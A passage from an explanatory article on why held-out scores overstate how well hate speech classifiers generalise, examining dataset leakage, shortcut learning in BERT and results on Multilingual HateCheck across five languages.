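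The other topic-based datasets also contain accidental clues. In Warner's, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. In Kumar's, common Arabic names are strongly associated with abuse. A moderation system that learned these associations would flag people for mentioning their own religion or giving their name.

Similar errors have appeared on live posts. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), people who knew the local context labelled new Facebook posts and compared their labels with a classifier's. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts that contained typical hate words and missed hateful posts without them. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of hand-built English test cases, revealed the same oversensitivity to keywords in two BERT models and two commercial systems.

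### Authors

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) investigated a second problem with Waseem and Hovy's dataset in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. Two users wrote 65% of the dataset's hateful tweets, and one of them wrote 96% of the racist ones. A program could therefore score well by recognising how these two people write. Arango and colleagues calculated that a rule that identified only these two users' tweets, using no information about hate speech, would achieve an F1 of 87.

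They then retested two systems from 2017 and 2018 that had the best published results on the dataset. The first two rows of the table give macro F1 for three classes (racist, sexist and neither), and the last two rows give it for two classes (hateful and not hateful).

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues' system | Agrawal and Awekar's system |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| After correcting the procedure | 73.1 | 79.6 |
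| A different Twitter dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Same dataset, authors not seen in training | 43.9 | 34.9 |

The first drop comes from leakage, not from dataset-specific features. Leakage means that information about the test examples reached the model during training. Badjatiya and colleagues learned their word vectors from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar made three copies of each hateful tweet before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

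Arango and colleagues put the chance that the three copies of a hateful tweet are divided between the training and test sets at 38%, if 15% of the data goes to the test set. This understates the problem, because when one copy is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.15² = 98%. A program that only looked up repeated tweets would therefore find nearly all the hateful tweets in the test set.

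The corrected scores of 73 and 80 were properly measured on held-out data, but they still greatly overstate performance on new authors. Agrawal and Awekar's system found only 3.5% of hateful tweets by new authors. A random split hides this failure because it puts tweets by the same two people in both the training and test sets.

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. After training on this mix, the two systems' F1 for the hateful class on the different Twitter dataset rose from about 21 to 53 and 62. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because both systems flagged far more tweets, both hateful and harmless. Badjatiya and colleagues' system found 64% of the hateful tweets, up from 12.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones, up from 4%. Its macro F1 rose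 only from 47.5 to 51.6, which is about what random guessing would score.

### Annotators

Annotators' habits can carry over from the training data to the test data in the same way. If annotators tend to mistake a dialect for abuse, the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, and a classifier scores higher by reproducing them. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) compared classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers flagged tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

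This comparison can't separate annotators' mistakes from sampling effects, since a keyword search may return mostly abusive tweets in one dialect and a wider mix in the other. A held-out test would not reveal either problem.

### Same data, same score, different model

Flawed datasets are only part of the explanation. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training examples.

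All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of simple sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. This usually works on the training data, but it fails on pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

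| Type of pair where the shortcut fails | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Extra clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 4% | 1% |

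Guessing would score 50%. Some models had evidently learned something about word order and others almost nothing, although their held-out scores differed by at most about a point. The 100 models were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories, though consistently bad on two of them.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many different sets of weights that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that had learned the shortcut and those that hadn't lay in separate "basins". A basin is a region of possible weights with low error, separated from other basins by regions with higher error.

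Repeating a held-out test won't uncover such differences. When Türker and colleagues fine-tuned the Turkish encoder TabiBERT five times on the same kind of task, its held-out scores had a standard deviation of only 0.13 points. The benchmark score was stable, but it doesn't show how the five models would do on a Turkish version of HANS. Comparing two encoders outside their training data therefore requires several fine-tuning runs of each, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

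### Japanese radiology reports

*ModernBERT is More Efficient than Conventional BERT for Chest CT Findings Classification* (2025) compared three Japanese encoders on detecting 18 findings, such as emphysema or a lung nodule, in chest CT reports. The researchers fine-tuned all three under the same conditions.

ModernBERT got all 18 findings right in 74.7% of the 150 test reports from the same dataset, and the older BERT Base did so in 72.7%, a difference of three reports. The researchers then collected 243 reports that radiologists had written in Japanese during routine work, and labelled them for the same findings. On these reports, BERT Base did better than both ModernBERT and the third encoder, JMedRoBERTa, and ModernBERT's accuracy fell the most.

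The trouble probably comes from the wording of the training reports. *Development of a Large-Scale Dataset of Chest Computed Tomography Reports in Japanese* (Yamagishi, 2025) describes how GPT-4o mini produced the dataset by machine translation. Radiologists revised the 150 test reports, but these were still translations, phrased much like the training data. Reports written directly in Japanese vary more in wording.

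It is less clear why ModernBERT's performance fell most. Its developers pretrained it on 4.4 trillion tokens of Japanese and English, so a shortage of text is an unlikely reason. Part of the problem seems to be calibration, meaning how well a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The encoders differed less in average precision, which measures whether a model ranks reports with a finding above those without it. ModernBERT could apparently still rank the reports fairly well, but its cutoff between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place. If so, a small set of labelled local reports might be enough to recover some of the loss.

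The size of such a drop can also depend on the measure. Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify sentences in Japanese radiology reports, using only synthetic reports. Overall performance declined on real reports, with accuracy between 78% and 81%. But precision for positive findings barely changed, and for one model it was 95.7% on synthetic reports and 95.2% on real ones.

### When do held-out scores predict performance elsewhere?

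Despite these failures, held-out scores are often a good guide to which model is better. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of image classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out images and on images from elsewhere. Accuracy usually fell on the outside images, but models that scored higher on the held-out images also tended to score higher on the outside ones. Across 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs, held-out accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the same test. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

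The relation is close to a straight line after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that

Φ⁻¹(outside accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

α is the strength of the signal separating the two classes, and γ is the amount of random variation, both measured in the new data relative to the old. If α / γ = 0.7, a model with 90% held-out accuracy scores about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% scores about 87.5%. Both scores drop considerably, but the models' ranking stays the same.

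The proof assumes that the new data weaken every part of the signal by the same proportion, and that any other change is random and unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. The "ferry" example violates this assumption because the signal from one word disappears while the rest stays as strong. Classifiers with similar held-out scores then see their scores fall by very different amounts, depending on how much they relied on that word. HANS also violates the assumption, because its designers deliberately chose sentences on which a known shortcut fails. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the new data.

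A high held-out score can also mislead when no adversary is involved. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital that used different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs per model, so luck in a single run can't be the whole explanation.

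The researchers suspect that outside accuracy is hard to predict partly because images from the same slide or hospital are similar. In a simulation with ordinary photographs, they replaced a varied test set with many altered copies of a few images, and outside accuracy became much harder to predict. A hate speech dataset in which two people wrote most of the hateful tweets may have the same weakness, because thousands of tweets from a few people provide far less independent evidence than thousands from many people.

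Miller and colleagues experimented on images, but they point to similar trends in concurrent work on language. There is some evidence against relying on held-out rankings in hate speech detection. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on tweets in several languages, sampled to represent a single day on Twitter. The detectors performed very poorly, especially in non-European languages. Google's Perspective, a commercial moderation tool, often did better than academic classifiers, although they had beaten it on traditional datasets. According to *HateDay*, this is probably because Perspective's developers optimised it for unseen, real-world text.

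Pretraining also matters. In two of Miller and colleagues' tests, image models pretrained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned followed the same line as models trained from scratch. In a third test, on photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations, the pretrained models followed a different line. Monolingual and multilingual encoders are pretrained on different text, so they could also follow different lines. Two encoders with the same held-out score could then perform quite differently on other material.

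## What happened when the same models were tested outside their own datasets?

Röttger and colleagues tested each of the 3,000 hate speech models from the five-language study on held-out tweets and on Multilingual HateCheck (MHC), a suite of hand-built test cases that none of the models had seen during fine-tuning. The results on the two tests differed greatly, partly because of how MHC works.

### How the suite was built

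*Multilingual HateCheck* (MHC; Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the English HateCheck test suite to ten more languages: Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It borrows functional testing from software engineering, where testers check each ability of a program separately. A functional test in MHC is a group of short statements that check the same thing, such as whether a model recognises a threat or avoids flagging a harmless sentence that contains a swear word.

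MHC's tests are based on the English suite. To choose the English tests, its developers interviewed 21 people at non-governmental organisations in the UK, the US and Germany whose work deals with online hate, and reviewed earlier research. MHC has 27 tests in each language except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out two of the English tests, on slurs that a group has reclaimed and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalent. It also adds spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, such as Arabic typed in Latin letters.

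For each language, one native speaker with experience of hate speech research or annotation wrote the cases. The writers started from the English cases but adapted them freely, since idioms and insults rarely translate literally. Nearly nine in ten cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which produce one sentence for each of the seven protected groups that the suite covers in that language. Women are included in all ten languages, but lower-caste people only in Hindi. Within a language, every group gets the same number of cases from the same templates, so a difference in accuracy between two groups can't come from one of them having harder sentences.

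The finished suite has 36,582 cases with an average length of 8.5 words, and 69.7% of them are hateful. Three native speakers checked each case against written guidelines. At least two of the three disagreed with the expert's label on 0.7% of cases in Italian, 2.4% in Spanish, 4.1% in Portuguese, 4.9% in Hindi, 7.1% in Arabic and 21.2% in French. The experts reviewed the disagreements, attributed nearly all of them to annotators not following the guidelines, and kept every case. That is easier to accept for the languages of the five-language study than for French, where the disagreement rate was much higher.

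### Similar words, different labels

Many of the harmless cases look like hateful ones. The sentences below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the suite.

| Sentence | Correct label | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| I hate immigrants. | hateful | open hostility |
| I have never hated immigrants. | not hateful | hate that the speaker negates |
| Anyone who writes "I hate immigrants" should be ashamed. | not hateful | counter-speech, a reply that opposes hate |
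| I hate this bus. | not hateful | abuse of an object |
| Immigrants don't deserve any sympathy. | hateful | a positive statement that the speaker negates |

Suppose a program flags every text that contains a form of "hate" and the name of a protected group. It gets the first and fourth sentences right, wrongly flags the second and third, and misses the fifth. The same rule might do quite well on a held-out set of tweets, because tweets that contain both "hate" and "immigrants" usually do express hatred of immigrants. The suite includes enough exceptions to make such a rule fail.

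### The first model tested on it

The suite's developers used it to test XLM-T, the multilingual encoder that the five-language study also used. They fine-tuned the model on that study's Spanish, Italian and Portuguese datasets, first on each separately and then on all three together. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| Language | Held-out, trained on this language | Held-out, trained on all three | MHC, trained on this language | MHC, trained on all three |
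|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.0 | 84.7 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 73.2 | 76.3 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| Portuguese | 75.3 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 68.5 |

The combined model scored 84.7 on held-out Spanish tweets but only 69.5 on the Spanish part of MHC. Some drop is expected because the suite contains far more difficult cases than a sample of tweets. The held-out scores also hid differences between models. Adding the two other languages changed the Italian held-out score by three points and the Italian MHC score by 16.

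The table gives the combined model's accuracy, in percent, on the individual tests, which show where it went wrong. The model had no Arabic or Hindi training examples.

| Functional test | Correct label | Italian | Portuguese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dehumanisation | hateful | 95 | 91 | 93 | 83 |
| Direct threat | hateful | 89 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | hateful | 52 | 77 | 77 | 64 |
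| Positive statement about a protected group | not hateful | 81 | 67 | 48 | 40 |
| Negated hate | not hateful | 34 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 38 | 22 | 10 | 17 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate without quoting it | not hateful | 32 | 25 | 10 | 14 |

The model was good at spotting threats and dehumanising language, but it flagged most of the sentences that reject hatred. Even in Spanish, its best language on held-out tweets, it correctly classified only about 35% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement and 40% of those that quote one to condemn it. A platform that relied on it would often remove posts that argue against hate speech. In Hindi, it flagged 60% of the sentences that say something nice about a protected group. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the model depends too much on key words and phrases, including the names of the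 groups themselves.

Performance also varied by group. On French sentences that were identical except for the group named, macro F1 was 70.9 when that group was women and 56.4 when it was gay people.

Newer and much larger models have some of the same problems. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) built a similar suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested twelve generative models on it. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did best in all four languages, with F1 scores between 80 and 89. The models handled threats, slurs and hateful swearing well. They did worst on the two kinds of counter-speech and still had difficulty with negated hate.

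### What would a program score without reading the text?

Because 70% of the cases in MHC are hateful, its scores need different reference points from those of the held-out tests, where hateful tweets are in the minority. As with the held-out tweets, a program that always answers "not hateful" has a macro F1 of q / (1 + q), where q is the share of harmless cases. In MHC, q is only 0.303:

macro F1 = 0.303 / 1.303 = 0.23

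For a program that always answers "hateful", the share of hateful cases takes the place of q:

macro F1 = 0.697 / 1.697 = 0.41

In each of the study's five languages, between 69.8% and 70.3% of the cases are hateful. Tossing a coin for each case therefore gives the same scores in every language: an F1 of 0.58 for the hateful class and 0.38 for the non-hateful class, or a macro F1 of 0.48.

A score of 0.23 therefore almost certainly means that a model flagged nothing or almost nothing. Slightly higher scores are hardly better. A model that found one in forty hateful cases and raised no false alarms would score 0.26.

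A score near 0.48 is harder to interpret because it could come from guessing or from a model that finds 30% of the hateful cases and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. The second model has learned something about hate speech but misses most of it.

### The results of the five-language study

The table gives macro F1 on MHC for all five setups, averaged over ten random samples of each size. As before, the last three columns are for XLM-T with a first round of fine-tuning on 20,000 English posts.

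| Language | Target-language tweets | Monolingual encoder | XLM-T | Dynabench first | Founta first | Kennedy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 200 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Portuguese | 20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Portuguese | 200 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
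| Portuguese | 2,000 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 20 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Italian | 200 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Italian | 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Hindi | 20 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 200 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Hindi | 2,000 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Arabic | 20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
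| Arabic | 200 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Arabic | 2,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With 20 tweets, no monolingual encoder clearly beats the better of the two constant answers. In Italian, the monolingual encoder scores 0.29 and XLM-T with Dynabench scores 0.79, a much larger gap than on held-out Italian tweets, where they score 0.40 and 0.63 at this size.

These low scores are averages, and some may combine models that behave quite differently. If seven of the ten Italian models flagged nothing and three flagged everything, their average would be 0.28. The Spanish encoder's score falls from 0.42 at 20 tweets to 0.32 at 50, but the drop is weak evidence about what it learned, because a program that flags everything would score 0.41. Röttger and colleagues also found that scores on MHC varied much more from one random sample to the next than held-out scores did.

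The comparison at 2,000 tweets matters more because the monolingual encoders did well on the held-out tests at that size. In Italian, the monolingual encoder had the highest held-out score of the five setups (0.79) but the lowest on MHC (0.48), which is no better than random guessing. The five setups' scores differed by at most 0.03 on held-out tweets but by up to 0.27 on MHC. In Spanish, the monolingual encoder scored 0.02 higher than XLM-T with Dynabench on held-out tweets but 0.16 lower on MHC.

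But the multilingual encoder doesn't do well on MHC by itself. At 2,000 tweets, plain XLM-T averages 0.45 over the five languages, compared with 0.44 for the monolingual encoders. Training XLM-T first on Founta's or Kennedy's posts raises its average by only about 0.01. Of the English datasets, only Dynabench makes a large difference at this size, raising the average to 0.59. People wrote both Dynabench's entries and MHC's cases by hand to be hard for classifiers.

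### Do more target-language tweets help?

In Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, more tweets make little difference to the models that started with English data. The score of the model that started with Dynabench falls slightly between 20 and 2,000 tweets in Spanish and Italian. More tweets do help the monolingual encoders and plain XLM-T.

Röttger and colleagues' Spanish scores kept rising beyond 500 tweets, although they write that no model benefits from more than about that many. The Spanish encoder scored 0.52 with 500 tweets, 0.60 with 1,000 and 0.64 with 2,000, and plain XLM-T improved by about as much. Neither model's scores clearly levelled off, so a larger Spanish dataset might have raised them further.

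In Hindi and Arabic, training on more tweets made the English-trained models worse. The next table shows how XLM-T, first trained on Founta's English posts, performed as Röttger and colleagues added Arabic tweets.

| Arabic tweets | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MHC | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

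As labelled tweets are added, the model loses nearly all of its ability to detect hate speech in MHC's sentences (second row). Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the extra labels were worth paying for. At 2,000 tweets, the model scores 0.70 on the first row's test but 0.26 on MHC, just above the score of a program that never flags anything. Dynabench delays the decline, but the Arabic score still falls from 0.67 with 10 tweets to 0.31 with 2,000.

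Röttger and colleagues blame the way the two datasets were collected. The Arabic tweets came from a search for keywords about hatred between Islamic sects, and the Hindi ones from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. The Arabic part of MHC is about other groups, including women, gay people, Jews and immigrants. A model that has learned to associate hate with a few sectarian topics would probably miss a hateful sentence about immigrants. As in the "ferry" problem, the model relies on familiar words, but here it misses hate when those words are absent.

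The low share of hateful tweets may also contribute. It is 12.3% in the Hindi dataset and 22.5% in the Arabic one, so a model can reduce its training error considerably just by flagging fewer tweets.

The first test of MHC supports the view that the problem lies in the datasets rather than the languages. XLM-T scored 59.4 out of 100 on the Arabic cases after training on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, and 51.3 after training on Italian alone. It scored 24 after training on 2,000 Arabic tweets, so those Arabic labels were less useful for this test than the labels from the other languages.

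### Hindi in two scripts

The Hindi results are also harder to interpret because MHC's Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as many people type the language online, rather than the standard Devanagari script. Das, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *HateCheckHIn*, showed how much this can matter. They fine-tuned mBERT on Hindi tweets from HASOC 2021, the competition that also supplied the Hindi data for the five-language study, and then tested it on their own Hindi cases.

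The model flagged 69% of the hateful cases in Devanagari, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, so it wasn't a good classifier in that script. It flagged none of the 310 hateful cases in Latin letters. A second mBERT, fine-tuned on a different Hindi dataset, flagged 59% of the cases in Latin letters, so the failure depends on the training tweets as well as the encoder.

The monolingual Hindi encoder's score of 0.23 at every sample size may therefore reflect an unfamiliar script more than a failure to generalise about hate speech. Script can't explain the Arabic results, since nearly all of MHC's Arabic cases are in Arabic script.

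### The same effect in newer models

Fine-tuning on social media posts can also lower generative models' scores on a functional suite. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on up to 5,000 labelled posts per language. All nine then scored higher on the suite in Vietnamese, but six scored lower in Indonesian, by up to ten points.

Ng and colleagues think uneven labels are a likely cause, since only 29% of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, compared with half of the Vietnamese ones. But when they tested the models on Mandarin cases from an earlier suite made for Singapore, seven of the nine also did worse, although half of the Mandarin training posts were hateful. For Mandarin, the researchers point instead to disguised spellings that are common in the test cases and may be rare in the training posts. Balancing the labels is therefore not enough if the training posts lack something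 the test includes.

### Do the results hold up in a rerun?

When Goldzycher and colleagues reran the study, the monolingual encoders' small lead on held-out tweets largely disappeared. The MHC results were more stable. The table gives macro F1 at 2,000 tweets, averaged over the five languages.

| Setup | Held-out, original | Held-out, rerun | MHC, original | MHC, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual encoder | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
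| XLM-T | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| XLM-T, Dynabench first | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The rerun also reproduced the decline in Hindi and Arabic. As the number of tweets rose from 20 to 2,000, the score of XLM-T with Dynabench fell from 0.61 to 0.35 in Arabic and from 0.57 to 0.36 in Hindi. In Italian at 20 tweets, the monolingual encoder scored 0.28 and XLM-T with Dynabench scored 0.82, very close to the original scores.

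Goldzycher and colleagues also had a model answer additional questions about each text, such as whether it is about a protected characteristic and whether it refers to something another person said. They then applied simple rules to the answers to cancel flags that were probably mistaken. This clearly improved the results on MHC for several setups, but mostly lowered them on held-out tweets. Two of the researchers had designed the rules after studying errors on the English HateCheck, so the improvement may partly come from fitting the rules to this kind of test.

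### What the researchers inferred

Röttger and colleagues conclude from these results that monolingual models' apparent strength on held-out test sets hides clear weaknesses that show up on MHC. They think these models are at greater risk of "overfitting to dataset-specific features" than multilingual models fine-tuned first on labelled examples in another language.

People can easily leave out the second half of that comparison when they repeat it. The two groups differ both in their pretraining languages and in whether they were trained on 20,000 labelled English posts, so the English posts alone might account for the gap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that monolingual models generally overfit more than multilingual ones, and the scores of plain XLM-T wouldn't support that claim either.

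Röttger and colleagues expected monolingual models to remain the better choice in languages with more resources, citing earlier comparisons. They recommended that developers not rely on a single held-out test set in the target language.

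## Do monolingual models overfit more, or does the extra English data explain the gap?

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned plain XLM-T on the same tweets as the monolingual encoders, so comparing them separates the effect of the encoder from that of the English posts. If monolingual pretraining itself caused more overfitting, the monolingual encoders' scores would drop more than plain XLM-T's between the held-out tweets and Multilingual HateCheck (MHC).

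Monolingual models' scores drop only slightly more than multilingual models' scores. The table gives macro F1 at 2,000 tweets, averaged over the five languages, with the drop calculated before rounding.

| Setup | Held-out tweets | MHC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual encoder | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| XLM-T | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| XLM-T, Founta first | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| XLM-T, Kennedy first | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
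| XLM-T, Dynabench first | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

The monolingual encoders drop 0.17 more than XLM-T with Dynabench does. Switching to XLM-T accounts for about 0.03 of the difference and adding Dynabench for the other 0.14. In the rerun by Goldzycher and colleagues, the two parts are 0.02 and 0.16.

On MHC alone, the monolingual encoder and plain XLM-T differ by no more than 0.03 in any language at 2,000 tweets. Across all 12 sample sizes and five languages, the monolingual encoder leads in 21 comparisons, XLM-T leads in 20, and 19 are ties. With 500 tweets or more, XLM-T leads in ten of 15 comparisons and the monolingual encoder in one, but eight of those ten leads are 0.03 or less.

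Italian is the exception, with XLM-T leading at every sample size but one, by an average of 0.08 from 200 tweets upwards. It also led in the rerun (0.59 against 0.54 at 2,000 tweets). Because the monolingual encoder had the higher held-out score in Italian, XLM-T's lead is the study's best evidence that a monolingual encoder can generalise worse from the same labels.

Spanish is the fairest comparison, because RoBERTuito and XLM-T were both pretrained on social media posts. With 300 or more tweets, their MHC scores never differ by more than 0.01.

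### What is special about Dynabench?

With only 20 tweets in the target language, all three English datasets seem to help. They raise XLM-T's average MHC score from 0.27 to 0.49 with Kennedy, 0.51 with Founta and 0.71 with Dynabench. But random guessing scores 0.48, so the gains from Kennedy and Founta may largely come from flagging some posts instead of almost none. With 2,000 tweets, Kennedy and Founta add only about 0.01. The benefit of fine-tuning on English first therefore depends on which English dataset is used.

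*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes how trained annotators created the deliberately difficult entries in the Dynabench dataset over four rounds. Models trained on the later rounds were harder to trick. About 15,000 of the roughly 40,000 entries are perturbations, which are versions of other entries altered to make the task harder. MHC contains many similar contrasts, such as a hateful sentence and its negation.

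The dataset and the test suite also share some creators. Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Talat (then Waseem), two of the four people who wrote *Learning from the Worst*, helped develop both the English HateCheck and MHC. Vidgen and colleagues had already reported that models trained on later rounds of the dataset did better on the English suite. MHC's writers started from the English cases, and the five-language study then showed that much of this benefit carries over to other languages. But these links make MHC a less independent test for a model trained on Dynabench than for one trained on Founta's tweets.

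The formal definition of hate speech probably doesn't explain Dynabench's advantage, because Röttger and colleagues chose all their datasets to fit the same definition. Researchers who worked on both projects may still have treated borderline cases, such as quoted hate, in the same way. The share of hateful posts is also an unlikely explanation, because it was almost as high in the sample from Kennedy's dataset, which hardly helped at 2,000 tweets.

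On held-out tweets, Dynabench has no such advantage. Goldzycher and colleagues attribute Dynabench's success on MHC to its match with the test conditions.

Another of their results supports this explanation. They combined XNLI training with their correction rules, which draw on errors on the English HateCheck and so reflect what the test contains. With this setup, XLM-T did better on MHC in many languages without any English hate speech data than with Founta's 20,000 labelled English tweets added.

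Ordinary tweets can help too if they are varied enough. When Röttger and colleagues first tested MHC, they trained one XLM-T model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets together, and three others on one language each. The combined model averaged 67 out of 100 across the ten MHC languages, while the other three averaged between 49 and 57. All four used the same pretrained encoder, so the gain comes from the labelled tweets. But the combined model was also trained on more tweets, so we can't tell from this experiment whether variety or quantity mattered more.

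### Groups missing from the training tweets

A model can do badly on MHC because its training labels cover a narrower task. The Italian dataset labels a tweet as hate speech only if it targets immigrants, Muslims or Roma. The Italian part of MHC covers immigrants, Muslims, women, gay people, trans people, black people and disabled people.

Suppose MHC's hateful cases were divided equally among the seven groups. A program that caught all the hate against immigrants and Muslims, missed all the hate against the other five groups and never raised a false alarm would then have a macro F1 of about 0.49. Of every 1,000 cases, it would find 200 of the 700 hateful ones and correctly classify all 300 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.44 on the hateful class and 0.55 on the other. The monolingual Italian encoder scored a macro F1 of 0.48 and plain XLM-T 0.51.

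The real models make different mistakes, including many false alarms. But the example shows that even a model that has learned its annotators' definition perfectly can score this low, so calling such a result overfitting is a little misleading.

The Spanish data came from a competition on hate against immigrants and women. Women are the only one of these targets among the seven groups in the Spanish part of MHC. The Portuguese data are broader. Their collectors searched 29 user profiles, 19 keywords and ten hashtags, and kept at most 200 tweets from each search. The monolingual encoder's score drops by 0.14 in Portuguese, 0.20 in Spanish and 0.31 in Italian, which fits the idea that narrow data cause larger drops.

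Three languages are too few to establish this, though, and the Portuguese labels are also the noisiest. Agreement between their annotators was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noisy labels lower the held-out score, which leaves less room for a drop.

The Hindi and Arabic datasets are narrower still, and nearly every model without English data scores at the floor on MHC in these languages. These results are good evidence that a held-out test can hide a weakness, but we can learn almost nothing from them about which kind of pretraining makes it worse. In practice, the comparison of encoders depends on the other three languages.

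### Script and dialect

MHC's Hindi cases are in Latin letters. Röttger and colleagues don't specify the script of their Hindi training tweets, but Das and colleagues' results with tweets from the same competition suggest that they are mostly in Devanagari.

If so, English data give XLM-T an advantage that has little to do with overfitting. English hate speech is written in Latin letters, and MHC's Hindi sentences include some English words, such as "gays". When fine-tuned on ten Hindi tweets, XLM-T scores 0.62 on these cases if it was first trained on English data from Dynabench, and 0.23 if it saw no English data.

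Dialect is another difference. MHC uses Egyptian Arabic, Argentinian Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. AraBERT was trained mostly on news, which is usually in standard Arabic, so Egyptian sentences may be harder for it. BERTimbau was built for Brazilian Portuguese, so dialect should not be a problem, yet it scored 0.14 lower on MHC than on held-out tweets.

Dialect doesn't explain XLM-T's failure in Arabic, because XLM-T did much better on the same Egyptian sentences after training on tweets in other languages. No comparable test exists for AraBERT, so dialect could still partly explain its poor performance.

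### The share of hateful texts

Macro F1 can also fall when a classifier's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a classifier catches 40% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on two sets of 1,000 posts, one with the same share of hateful posts as the Hindi tweets and the other with roughly the same share as MHC.

| | 12.3% hateful | 70% hateful |
|---|---|---|
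| Hateful posts caught | 49 | 280 |
| Hateful posts missed | 74 | 420 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 26 | 9 |
| Harmless posts left alone | 851 | 291 |
| F1, hateful class | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| F1, other class | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The score falls by 0.15 although the classifier is equally good at recognising hate on both tests. On the first test, the 74 hateful posts it misses hardly affect the F1 of the much larger harmless class. On the second, it labels 420 hateful posts as harmless, more than the 291 harmless posts it labels correctly.

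The change in the share of hateful posts can explain part of the Hindi results. A classifier that catches 20% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones scores 0.61 at the held-out test set's share, close to the Hindi encoder's score of 0.60 on that set. When 70% of posts are hateful, the same classifier scores 0.42. The Hindi encoder scored 0.23 on MHC, so the change in share might explain about half of the drop, but the encoder must also have missed far more hate than it did on the held-out test.

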